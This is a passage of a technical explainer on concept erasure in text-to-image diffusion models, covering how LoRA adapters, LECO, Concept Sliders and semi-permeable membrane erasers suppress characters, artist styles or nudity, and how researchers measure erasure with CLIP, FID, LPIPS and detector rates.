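# LoRA and plug-in adapters for erasing concepts from image generators

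## How image generators work and how an adapter changes them

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Such models train on enormous collections of captioned images from the web, and so learn to draw things that their makers or other people don't want them to draw, such as copyrighted characters, the styles of living artists, and nudity. Concept erasure tries to stop a trained model from drawing one of these things without damaging its other abilities. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods into three groups. Some retrain part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Others calculate new weights from a formula, and the rest leave the weights alone and intervene during generation.

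Adapters don't quite fit that scheme. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, stored in its own file, that a user loads on top of a model whose own weights stay frozen. It has to be trained, as in the first group, but whoever runs the model can remove it. An adapter trained to stop the model from drawing a concept is an eraser, and that concept is its target.

### From noise to picture

Research on erasure developed around Stable Diffusion, a model with publicly available weights. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes its design, which has three parts. An autoencoder compresses pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and expands latents back into pictures. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. A text encoder, taken from a model called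 CLIP, converts the prompt into vectors. The U-Net is the network that uses these vectors to generate a latent for the autoencoder to expand, and nearly everything about erasers concerns its weights.

The U-Net's one task is to predict noise. In training, a program compresses a captioned image, adds random noise ε to the latent, and adjusts the weights θ so that the network's prediction comes closer to the noise that went in:

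L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here z_t is the noisy latent, t is its noise level, c is the encoded caption, and E denotes the average over many images, noise samples and noise levels. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each of some tens of steps, the network predicts the noise in the latent and the program removes part of it. The autoencoder then expands the result. The prompt affects the picture only through these predictions, so changing what the network predicts for "Snoopy" changes the picture.

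Text enters the U-Net through layers that perform cross-attention. Each such layer computes a query vector for every location in the image, and a key vector and a value vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, they combine as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key vector. The softmax turns the match between a location's query and each token's key into weights that sum to one, so a location takes in most from the tokens that match it best. Keys and values come from multiplying the text vectors by two learned matrices, which makes those matrices an obvious place to intervene. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, call cross-attention a "gateway to the prompt". They compared two similar pictures of a car generated from different prompts. The contribution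 of cross-attention depended on whether the word "car" was there, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, helped form the car either way. An edit to the cross-attention weights therefore acts mostly when the prompt names the target. That suits an artist's name better than it suits nudity, which can turn up without anyone asking for it.

One more mechanism matters, because it multiplies whatever an eraser does. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a network with the condition randomly removed from some examples, so that it learned to predict noise both with and without one. For Stable Diffusion v1-4 the proportion was 10%, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which covers the whole first series of the model. At each step of generation the network then runs twice, once with the prompt c and once with an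 empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅))

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1, the formula gives the plain prediction for the prompt. Larger values improve quality but reduce variety. The sample code on the model card sets s to 7.5.

This formula shows why the empty prompt comes up so often in work on erasers. If an eraser shifts the prediction for one prompt by Δ and leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, the guided prediction moves by 7.5Δ, so a small edit has a large effect. But the model uses the empty-prompt prediction for every image it makes. If an eraser shifts that prediction by Δ and leaves the prediction for an unrelated prompt unchanged, the guided prediction for the unrelated prompt moves by 6.5Δ in the opposite direction. Changes like this, to images unrelated to the target, are called collateral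 change.

### What a low-rank adapter does to a layer

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, came from work on language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each. Their method freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + αBA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is called the rank. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Training then updates only A and B.

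The first block of Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 320 channels, and the text vectors have a length of 768, according to the configuration file published by the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The matrix that turns text vectors into keys in that block is therefore 320 by 768, or 245,760 weights. A rank-4 LoRA needs 4 × 320 numbers for B and 4 × 768 for A, a total of 4,352, or about 1.8% of the original. A rank-1 LoRA needs 1,088, or 0.4%. The saving is proportionally greater in larger layers. In the widest blocks, which have 1,280 channels, the same matrix has 983,040 weights and a rank-4 adapter has 8,192, or about 0.8%.

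An adapter this small can change a layer's output in only a few directions. At rank 4, A reduces each 768-number text vector to four numbers, and B uses them to mix four fixed output vectors. Whatever the prompt, the adapter can move the output only along combinations of those four directions. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses rank 1 for its eraser, so there is a single direction, and the text determines only how far the output moves along it. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. However, they tested language tasks, so their result does not show how many directions are needed to suppress a cartoon dog in all its poses.

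The remaining symbol, α, is the adapter scale. Hu and colleagues use the letter for a constant that they choose before training and divide by r, but one can absorb that constant into B and use α for the number a user sets when loading the file. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) relies on being able to adjust α after training. At zero the adapter has no effect, at one it applies in full, and a user can also choose values in between or above one. Doubling α doubles the change to the weights but does not necessarily double the visible change in the image, because the model produces the image through many nonlinear layers and dozens of denoising steps.

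This also applies beyond Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* uses the same update, with the same kind of scaling factor, to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, a later image generator.

### Checkpoints and adapter files

A checkpoint is a complete saved set of a model's weights. Stable Diffusion v1 has four. CompVis, the group that published the model card, trained v1-1 from scratch, continued from there for 515,000 steps to get v1-2, and then continued from v1-2 in two separate runs to get v1-3 and v1-4. A community fine-tune is a checkpoint that someone made by training a public base model further, often towards a particular look, and then shared. Lyu and colleagues tested their erasers on three heavily downloaded fine-tunes: Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. A merged checkpoint is made without further training. Its maker averages or adds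 the weights of existing checkpoints entry by entry, which is possible because models from the same family have matrices of the same shapes.

A user can also load an adapter onto a checkpoint other than the one it was trained on, as long as the matrix shapes match. The sum W + αBA is defined for any 320 by 768 matrix W, but whether it still erases the concept has to be tested. Using an eraser on another checkpoint without retraining it is called transfer. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing supply of ready-made LoRAs on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

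Users can do most of what they need with an adapter through a few commands. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the adapter guide for its Diffusers library, describes these commands and gives a typical file size of a couple of hundred megabytes. Loading attaches the file to the model. Disabling switches it off but keeps it in memory, and unloading removes it and restores the underlying weights. The user can also change the adapter's scale while a picture is being generated, for instance starting strong and fading out. Erasure done this way works only while the adapter is loaded and enabled.

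Loading several adapters at once, each still a separate file with its own scale, is stacking. The layer then computes

W′ = W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + …

Nothing in the sum keeps the erasers' outputs separate, so if two erasers respond to the same text vector, their effects combine. This can help or do harm. Interference is the loss of erasure or image quality that can result.

To fuse an adapter, the program does the addition once and writes W′ over W. The result is an ordinary matrix of 245,760 numbers, and the user can save the whole model as a new checkpoint that needs no adapter file. Hu and colleagues, who call this step merging, valued it because the fused model runs exactly as fast as the original. They also noted that subtracting BA recovers W. The Diffusers library offers that subtraction only if the user fused a single LoRA. To undo the fusing of several, the user has to reload the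 original model.

### Training an eraser without pictures

Most of the erasers that matter here share one training idea, and it needs no image collection. The unedited model already makes different predictions for "Van Gogh" and for an empty prompt, so a frozen copy of it can act as the teacher. In Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, the edited model's prediction for the target concept c has to match

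ε_frozen(z_t, ∅) − η · (ε_frozen(z_t, c) − ε_frozen(z_t, ∅))

which is the guidance formula with its sign reversed: the concept now pushes the picture away from itself, with strength η. At η = 0 the target prompt simply yields what the empty prompt would. Lyu and colleagues put a chosen surrogate concept where the empty prompt stands, so that a request for the Joker can produce Batman, though for their main results they too left the surrogate empty. ESD itself writes the change into the model's own weights, which Gandikota and colleagues present as permanent removal. Restrict the same training to A and B, and the product is an adapter.

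### How researchers measure erasure

An evaluation has to check separately whether the model has lost the target concept and whether it has kept everything else. Lyu and colleagues test how a model draws a character, either the target or one that should be unaffected, by inserting the character's name into 80 sentence templates and generating ten pictures from each, 800 in all.

**CLIP score** is the usual measure of how much of the target concept remains in an image. CLIP maps images and texts into a common space, and the score is based on the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the concept's. A lower score means less of the target. The original formula, restated in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), sets negative cosines to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports the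 plain cosine, so scores from different papers may use different scales. Lyu and colleagues give the unedited model a score of 74.43 for Snoopy, which is consistent with the 2.5 formula times 100 and corresponds to a cosine near 0.30. Even the most thorough method in their comparison only lowered the score to 44.50, so successful erasure should not be expected to bring it to zero.

The score also covers the whole picture, including the background. When Lyu and colleagues removed the two components of their Mickey Mouse eraser that protect other concepts, the score fell from 63.04 to 45.68. They attribute the drop to changes in the background, because Mickey was already missing from their sample pictures. They may well be right, but if so, a reader who has only the scores cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a half-erased character or a well-preserved background.

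**CLIP error rate** is the share of pictures that CLIP assigns to the surrogate when the only options are the surrogate and the target. A higher rate means better erasure. The unedited model scored 0.62% on Snoopy, which is five pictures out of 800. A ruined picture can count as a success, and a picture barely closer to the target counts the same as a perfect likeness. When the surrogate is an empty prompt, it is also unclear what it means for a picture to resemble it.

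**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole sets of images. A program passes each picture through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, and a lower score means they are more alike. In erasure papers, the choice of sets matters a great deal. Lyu and colleagues compute one FID between the edited and original models' pictures of a given non-target concept, which would be zero if the edit left those pictures unchanged. They also compute a general FID between the edited model's pictures for some 30,000 everyday captions and natural images. When they used ESD to erase Snoopy, the general FID barely moved, from 13.24 to 13.68, but the FID between the edited and original models' pictures of Mickey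 Mouse was 129.07. The general FID alone would make the edit look nearly harmless.

*Neural Approximate Mirror Maps for Constrained Diffusion Models* (2024) describes FID as a biased estimator that depends heavily on the number of samples, and follows the standard practice of using 50,000 in each of the two image sets being compared. With 800, the scores are useful for ranking methods within one paper but for little else. *TRIG* (2026) cites earlier findings that resizing and compression change the score, and that the bias varies with the model being tested. *CADMA* (2026) notes that because FID is a single number, a worse score doesn't show whether the images are lower in quality or only less varied.

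**LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a vision network extracts from two pictures, typically one from the model with the adapter and one without. It gives zero for identical images. Gandikota and colleagues use it in *Concept Sliders* to check how far an edit strays from the original picture. It detects changes that FID loses by averaging over many images, such as a dog moving from the left of the frame to the right. It does not measure whether a change matters, and an eraser should produce a large value on the target concept.

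**Detector rates** are the standard measure for nudity. Researchers generate images from I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and count what an automatic nudity detector finds. The counts depend on the detector and on whether researchers count pictures or body parts. Gandikota and colleagues report 796 pictures with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, whose makers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, a fall of 48%. Lyu and colleagues, counting body parts with version 3 of the NudeNet detector, put the reduction for the version 2 models at under 30%. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Detectors also miss nudity and raise false alarms, and a model that can no longer draw people properly would score very well.

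All five measures depend on the chosen prompts. A low rate on I2P, or on 80 templates, applies to users who are not trying to get around the eraser.

### Four views of what an adapter is for

Developers build these erasers with different uses in mind. Some treat the adapter as a strength setting that the user can turn up or down. Others treat it as a reusable part that they train once and then load onto any number of checkpoints. A third group wants to change the model's weights permanently, and uses the adapter as an efficient way to compute an edit that they then fuse into the weights. A fourth group gives control to the operator of an image service, who applies the eraser through a gate, a rule that sets its strength for each prompt according to how closely the prompt matches the target concept.

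These views differ on how thoroughly an adapter can erase a concept, compared with retraining the model's own weights, and on whether several erasers still work when they share a model. They also differ on whether an eraser carries over to community fine-tunes and merged checkpoints, and on what erasure protects against once users decide which files to load.

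## Erasure as a strength setting for the user: LECO and Concept Sliders

Gandikota and colleagues designed ESD to change a model's own weights because they thought filters and other measures that act at generation time were too easy to get around. By June 2023, p1atdev had adapted their training method in *LECO* (short for "low-rank adaptation for erasing concepts"), a set of scripts that keeps ESD's objective but trains only a LoRA. The LoRA is applied at generation time, so the user decides whether to use it and how strongly.

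That would be a step backwards for a safeguard, but p1atdev wanted more than a safeguard. The scripts can emphasise and swap concepts as well as erase them, and one of the published examples is an adapter that puts cat ears on anime characters or keeps them off. Later that year Gandikota and colleagues developed the idea further in *Concept Sliders*, whose reference list credits LECO to Tingrui Zhou, the paper's third author. On their project page, they describe an artist who spends hours on a prompt, gets the right scene, and then can't make the person slightly older or the storm slightly milder, because changing the prompt changes the whole picture. On this view, erasing something means turning it down as far as the person making the picture chooses.

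### How LECO specifies an eraser

A LECO user writes a short file with four prompts, an action and a number. The table shows p1atdev's example, which erases Van Gogh, beside the example age slider from Gandikota and colleagues' code, which uses the same fields.

| Field | What it sets | Van Gogh eraser | Age slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The prompt whose results should change | "van gogh" | "person" |
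| Positive | The concept to move away from or towards | "van gogh" | "old person" |
| Unconditional | The prompt to compare the positive one with | empty | "young person" |
| Neutral | The starting point for the new prediction | empty | "person" |
| Action | Away from the concept, or towards it | erase | enhance |
| Guidance scale | How far to move | 1 | 4 |

A tutorial from August 2023 explains how these combine. According to bdsqlsz (2023), in *【GoodBye,AllQualityWords】bdsqlsz LoRA training Advanced Tutorial(3)*, the action only determines a sign. In the notation used for ESD, with g for the guidance scale in the file, the LoRA learns to make the model's prediction for the target prompt equal to

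ε(neutral) − g · (ε(positive) − ε(unconditional)) for "erase"

ε(neutral) + g · (ε(positive) − ε(unconditional)) for "enhance"

where all the predictions on the right come from the frozen model. With p1atdev's Van Gogh settings, the first line becomes ε(∅) − 1 · (ε("van gogh") − ε(∅)). That is the ESD objective with η = 1.

LECO is more general than ESD because it keeps the target separate from the positive prompt. The tutorial's example uses this to improve image quality rather than to erase a concept. People who use anime models often add words such as "masterpiece, best quality" to every prompt. bdsqlsz sets the target to the standard anime-model tag "1girl", the positive prompt to a list of such words, the unconditional prompt to "worst quality, low quality, ugly", and g to 12. The finished adapter is meant to make "1girl" alone give the polished result. Training takes about 20 minutes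 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an hour for its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). p1atdev asks for a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory.

The neutral prompt determines whether a given g weakens a concept or removes it. Adding the painter's name changes the prediction by d = ε("van gogh") − ε(∅). If the neutral prompt is empty, the eraser's target is ε(∅) − g·d. For any g above zero, this is past the empty prompt's prediction, in the direction away from "van gogh". If the neutral prompt is "van gogh", the target is ε(∅) + (1 − g)·d, so g = 0.5 only halves the effect of the name.

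Half the effect is still a lot, because the model's own guidance multiplies it afterwards. At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, a halved d contributes 3.75·d to the guided prediction, which is exactly what the unedited model would compute at a guidance scale of 3.75. It would still be painting a Van Gogh. The eraser needs a g of about 0.87 before the name counts for no more than it does in the plain, unguided prediction, and a g of 1 before it counts for nothing. (This assumes that the LoRA matches its training objective exactly and doesn't change the empty-prompt prediction. Real adapters do neither perfectly.)

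### The Concept Sliders objective

Gandikota and colleagues arrive at almost the same formula from a statement about probabilities. Suppose that a user wants pictures of a target c_t, say a person, to show more of an attribute c₊ (old) and less of an attribute c₋ (young). Let P(X | c_t) be the probability that the original model produces picture X for the target prompt. The slider should replace this with a new distribution P*:

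P*(X | c_t) ∝ P(X | c_t) · (P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X))^η

The fraction is large for pictures that look old rather than young, so those become more probable, and η sets how much more. Nothing here requires a classifier that recognises age. By Bayes' rule, P(c₊ | X) = P(X | c₊) · P(c₊) / P(X), and likewise for c₋. The P(X) terms cancel in the fraction. P(c₊) and P(c₋) don't depend on the picture, so they disappear when one takes the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to X:

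∇ log P*(X | c_t) = ∇ log P(X | c_t) + η · (∇ log P(X | c₊) − ∇ log P(X | c₋))

Each gradient is the direction in which a picture would have to change to become more probable under that prompt. A diffusion model supplies these directions already. At any given noise level, its noise prediction is the gradient for the noisy picture multiplied by a negative number, and that number is the same for every prompt. It therefore drops out, which leaves

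ε*(x_t, c_t, t) ← ε(x_t, c_t, t) + η · (ε(x_t, c₊, t) − ε(x_t, c₋, t))

The left side is what the model with the LoRA should predict, and the frozen model computes the right side. This is LECO's "enhance" formula with c_t as both the target and the neutral prompt. It also covers erasing, because it becomes the weaker of the two recipes above when c_t and c₋ are both the concept and c₊ is an empty prompt.

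The new element is a list of things to hold fixed. The authors found that one pair of prompts often moves more than the intended attribute, because the model's idea of "old person" differs from its idea of "young person" in other ways too. Their code documentation warns that an age slider makes all the old people male. So they write each pair several times, adding the same further attribute p to both sides, and sum over the list:

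ε*(x_t, c_t, t) ← ε(x_t, c_t, t) + η · Σ_p (ε(x_t, (c₊, p), t) − ε(x_t, (c₋, p), t))

For age and race, the pairs are "Asian old person" and "Asian young person", with a similar pair for each of the other races. Both prompts in a pair name the same race, so subtracting one from the other should mostly cancel out race and leave age. As written, the formula adds the differences instead of averaging them, so a longer list of pairs also makes the edit stronger at the same η.

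Concept Sliders tests the list on 2,500 images made with an age slider, counting how often the person's race or gender changed. This happened in 36% of images without the list and 10% with it, so an artist who ages a character still risks changing those traits. The list also protects only what someone thought to include, and the paper calls for an automatic way to choose the entries. Choosing them is harder for a user who wants to turn down a concept, since there is no obvious list of everything that removing Van Gogh might disturb.

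### One file, many strengths

A LoRA trained once on this objective can work at a range of strengths because the network's output shifts roughly in proportion to the adapter scale α, as long as the change to the weights is small. Training at α = 1 teaches the adapter to shift the prediction by η times the difference between the attributes. The shift is then about twice as large at α = 2, about half as large at α = 0.5, and in the opposite direction at α = −1.

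For the bare prompt "van gogh", the unedited model predicts ε(∅) + d, and the model with the Van Gogh eraser at full strength predicts ε(∅) − d. At strength α, the prediction should be close to ε(∅) + (1 − 2α)·d, so the name has no effect at α = 0.5 and a reversed effect at α = 1. At α = −1 the coefficient is 3, and the adapter strengthens the name's effect instead of erasing it. p1atdev published comparison pictures at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, with the model's guidance scale at 7. By this estimate, those settings are equivalent to guidance scales of 21, 7 and −7. A nudity eraser trained the same way would likewise amplify nudity at negative strengths.

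ESD originally made an edit stronger by retraining with a larger η. Gandikota and colleagues state that scaling α after training "produces the same effect" without retraining. They don't report a side-by-side comparison, and the reasoning above supports their claim only as long as the network's output changes in proportion to α. Retraining with a larger η would let the LoRA find new weights that fit the more distant objective, while scaling can only multiply the existing ones.

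Later work suggests that a user who turns up the slider to make sure a concept is erased can ruin the image. *HyperErase* (2026) describes a network, trained on a collection of ESD erasers, that generates a LoRA eraser from a text description of the concept. The generated weights are sometimes too large. They still point in the erasing direction, but the U-Net then receives latents unlike any it learned to denoise, and the images break down.

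The number on the slider also has no fixed meaning. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original evaluation used only scales between −3 and 3, which misses most of the useful range for some concepts. In its smile example, the edit doesn't level off until a scale of 8. The paper also found that equal steps in scale don't produce equal changes in the picture, so an age slider may skip whole decades. *CASL* (2026), a study of how diffusion models represent concepts, uses Concept Sliders as a baseline at strengths from 1 to 128. An instruction such as "load this eraser at 1.5" is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings and the sampling procedure.

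### When a negative scale is not the opposite

Flipping the sign of a slider's scale reverses the direction of the edit but does not necessarily produce the opposite picture. The training formula for text sliders covers only positive scales, so a negative scale is an extrapolation, and whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

Gandikota and colleagues plotted the change in CLIP score for 15 sliders at 12 scales. The curves were symmetrical where the language has a word for each end, such as "expensive" and "cheap". Where one end is the absence of something, as in "no glasses", the negative range was cut short. They attribute this to such concepts being harder to negate. It may also be that most people in the original pictures have no glasses, which leaves little to remove and little room for the score to fall. An eraser has to produce absence, so the weaker, negative half of the plot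 is the one that matters for erasure.

p1atdev is more confident about the cat ears. That adapter learned to give "1girl" the prediction for "1girl, cat ears", and the documentation promises that ears will always appear at scales from 1 to 3 and never at −1 to −3. But the comparison published with it uses scales of 0, 2, 3 and 4, so it doesn't test the promise about negative scales. For the Van Gogh and Mona Lisa erasers, p1atdev did publish pictures at both signs, along with checks on an unrelated prompt: a Monet landscape for one and a cute cat for the other. Each comparison uses a single prompt and a single random seed. That is enough to show someone how the control works, but not to say how often it does.

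Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, ran into the asymmetry when switching lamps on and off in photographs of rooms. They treat the sign of the adapter scale as a control and run the model at both +s and −s during training, so that half the difference between the two runs gives a clean direction for switching a lamp on. To switch it off, they trained a separate adapter instead of using the negative side, because a lit lamp washes out shadows and the colours of nearby materials, and the model has to generate what the glare had hidden. The comparison with erasure is imperfect, since their model has to preserve an existing photograph, while an eraser in a text-to-image model starts from noise and can put anything plausible in the gap. Still, adding and removing can be different tasks, and someone who mainly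 wants removal would do better to train for it directly than to train an "add" slider and run it backwards.

### Switching the adapter on late

Gandikota and colleagues set the slider's α to zero for the first steps of generation, so the original model lays out the picture, and then switch the adapter on for the rest. They borrowed the idea from SDEdit, an image-editing method. The delay keeps the composition steady and lets the user choose from a wider range of scales while the picture still resembles the original.

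Switching the slider on later also weakens the edit. Noise levels in Stable Diffusion run from 1000 down to 0, and the authors varied the level at which the slider came on while keeping its scale fixed, again with 2,500 images. Switching on earlier produced a larger change in CLIP score, meaning a stronger edit, and a larger LPIPS distance, meaning a less faithful picture. They recommend switching on between 750 and 850, which leaves the adapter off for roughly the first eight to twelve steps in a run of 50 evenly spaced steps. *CASL* switches on at 500, which may partly explain why its strengths have to go so high.

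Starting the adapter partway through denoising is a sensible tradeoff for a slider that ages a face, but a poor one for an eraser. Ezra and colleagues, who use the same technique, explain that the early steps fix the main theme of the picture and the later ones adjust the chosen attribute. If the theme is Snoopy, a dog-shaped outline is already in place when an eraser starts at step ten. The eraser might still change the markings, or a painting's brushwork, but the late start that best preserves the composition also preserves an unwanted character. None of these papers measures how late an eraser can start and still remove an object.

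### What the tests measured

*Concept Sliders* reports its main results for four attributes. The first number in each cell below is the change in CLIP score towards a description of the edit, where higher means a stronger effect. The second is LPIPS, where lower means less disturbance to the original picture. Prompt-to-Prompt adds a word to the prompt but reuses the original picture's attention patterns. Prompt composition starts from the plain prompt and mixes in other prompts partway through generation.

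| Attribute | Concept Sliders | Prompt-to-Prompt | Prompt composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 / 0.06 | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 |
| Hair | 5.59 / 0.10 | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 |
| Rust | 7.60 / 0.09 | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 |

The age slider is the clearest success, with the strongest edit and less than half the disturbance of either alternative. For the sky there is almost nothing between the slider and prompt composition. The authors write that their method consistently gets the higher CLIP change, which is true of three rows; Prompt-to-Prompt is slightly ahead on rust, though it disturbs the picture far more. (They also trained a version without the low-rank limit, which disturbed pictures more, and demonstrated up to 50 sliders running together.)

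All of these figures come from one positive scale, so they measure adding age or rust, not removing anything. Ezra and colleagues also criticize the CLIP change itself, showing pairs of sliders in which the one with the higher score barely changes the picture at most settings, or changes it in one abrupt jump.

Concept Sliders comes closer to suppression with a slider for fixing hands, which SDXL often drew with missing, extra or misplaced fingers. The slider was trained towards "realistic hands, five fingers, 8k hyperrealistic hands" and away from "poorly drawn hands, distorted hands, misplaced fingers". Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked for faults in 150 pictures made without the slider and 150 made with it, using the same prompts and seeds. A majority of raters found something wrong with the hands in 62% of the pictures without the slider and 22% of those with it. This is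 a large improvement, but about a third of the original rate of faults remains.

A second slider, for general repair, won 80% of 250 paired comparisons for realism. FID scores contradicted this result, improving when the authors ran the slider backwards to distort the pictures, so anyone tuning it by FID alone would have turned it the wrong way.

Reducing an attribute such as age is different from erasing a concept. Every person in a picture has some age, so turning it down gives a younger person, and no setting removes age entirely. A character such as Snoopy is either in the picture or not, and a faint Snoopy has not been removed. Removal should therefore be measured by the proportion of pictures in which the target is still recognisable when the prompt names it. The average shift can't show this, because it can be large even when the eraser works perfectly on nine pictures and not at all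 on the tenth.

By that standard, the attribute tests measured strengthening, and the plots of 15 sliders measured both strengthening and weakening. Only the hands study counted how often something unwanted remained, and its prompts had not asked for deformed hands. Its slider had to correct a flaw that appeared unprompted, whereas an eraser has to suppress something the prompt explicitly requests, and the model's guidance multiplies the effect of that request several times over. These results give good reason to use sliders as creative controls, but little evidence on whether a slider can stop a model from drawing a character.

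### Suppression without a trained adapter

Letting the user set the strength may not require an adapter. Ezra and colleagues point out that the frozen model can compute the right side of the slider formula during generation. At each step, their FreeSliders method runs the model on the base, positive and negative prompts and combines the three predictions directly, so it needs no training or adapter file.

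The paper tests FreeSliders on ten concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, making 100 sliders for each. Instead of the CLIP change, it measures how far apart the two ends of a slider are in meaning, how evenly the steps fall between them, and how much else changes. FreeSliders scored 2.85 for range against 2.54 for the trained sliders, a modest difference given a spread of about 0.8 on both figures. It changed the rest of the picture much less (0.018 against 0.062), while the trained sliders had slightly more even steps. The paper also offers an automatic procedure that finds where a slider levels off and respaces its settings, which improved the overall score of both methods. The procedure needs 390 sample images per concept and takes 31 minutes, compared with 22 minutes to train a slider.

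Whether FreeSliders saves time depends on how many images the user makes. It took 9.5 seconds per image, compared with 6.5 for a trained adapter, so the extra time adds up to the training time after about 440 images. Skipping the training is faster for someone trying out an idea, but the adapter is better for someone who wants to suppress the same concept in everything they make. All ten tests again concerned attributes, so they don't show whether the training-free version removes a concept any better.

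Most users already have a simpler tool. According to *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025), the negative prompt is the most widely used way to suppress content, although no paper ever proposed it. The user types the unwanted thing into a second box, and the program puts that text where the empty prompt stands in the guidance formula. With N for the negative prompt and P for the ordinary one, the guided prediction is

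ε(N) + s · (ε(P) − ε(N)) = ε(P) + (s − 1) · (ε(P) − ε(N))

The second form shows that the model moves away from N with a strength of s − 1, or 6.5 at the usual setting. A user who wants more suppression has to raise s, which also makes the model follow the rest of the prompt more rigidly. A slider has a separate number for suppression, which is an advantage for fine adjustment. The size of this advantage is unknown because neither Gandikota and colleagues nor Ezra and colleagues include the negative prompt in their main comparisons.

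Sridhar and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts in Diffusion*, put the control in the text instead and leave the U-Net unchanged. They learn a single vector of 768 numbers, which takes up about 3 KB, compared with nearly 9 MB for a LoRA slider. To erase a concept, they reverse the sign in the slider objective and overwrite the vector for the concept's own name, so that naming it in a prompt produces the edited version. Of the slider papers, this one comes closest to erasure in the sense of blocking a concept the user asks for. But the evidence is a handful of pictures in which Van Gogh's style, nudity and a bus disappear, and they don't report how often the method fails. When Ezra and colleagues tested Prompt Sliders on ordinary attributes, the range was 0.08, which is close to no effect.

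Trained sliders have become a standard option in hobbyists' software. LECO drew on *sd scripts*, a collection of training scripts for Stable Diffusion. In March 2026, version 0.10.2 of that collection added LECO training for Stable Diffusion and SDXL. In *Qwen Image*, the developer ostris offers a detail slider for the newer Qwen-Image model that removes detail at −1 and adds it at 1. Gandikota and colleagues' code can train sliders for FLUX.1, but they call this experimental and ask users to be patient if the results are worse than for SDXL.

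## Erasure as a reusable adapter for many models

A slider serves one person working on one picture, while Lyu and colleagues had the operators of image services in mind. Their list of concepts to erase grows as laws and social norms change, and hobbyists keep releasing new checkpoints that can draw all of those concepts. If every erasure means retraining a model's weights, then removing 20 concepts from five checkpoints requires 100 erasures, and each new concept adds five more.

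An alternative is to train one eraser per concept and keep the erasers in a library. An operator picks the ones that local rules require and loads them onto whatever checkpoint the service runs. The amount of training depends on the number of concepts, not the number of models.

An eraser in such a library has to remove its target while changing little else. It will be loaded while people ask for thousands of other things, often alongside other erasers, so even small unintended changes add up. Most of the design deals with this problem. The adapter is called a semi-permeable membrane, or SPM, because it should block one concept and let the rest through.

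### One vector to detect, one to correct

An SPM is a rank-1 LoRA in which each of the two thin matrices has shrunk to a single vector. For a layer that computes Wx from its input x, the eraser changes the output to

y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

The dot product v_reg · x is a single number that measures how much of the target the input contains. It determines how much of the correction vector v_sig to add.

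A toy layer with three inputs and two outputs shows the effect. The rows of W are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), v_reg = (0, 0, 0.5), and v_sig = (−4, −2). The inputs below are invented, but the unrelated concept, "legislator", comes from Lyu and colleagues' tests.

| Concept | Input x | Original output Wx | v_reg · x | Correction | New output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (target) | (1, 0, 2) | (5, 2) | 1 | (−4, −2) | (1, 0) |
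| Mickey | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.5 | (−2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Legislator | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The third input number might represent "cartoon character". Snoopy's value is high, so he gets the full correction, while the legislator's is zero and he passes through unchanged. Mickey's value is in between, so he gets half of the correction meant for Snoopy. The detector is a weighted sum with no threshold, so anything that partly resembles the target is partly erased. An input with a negative third number would get the correction in reverse.

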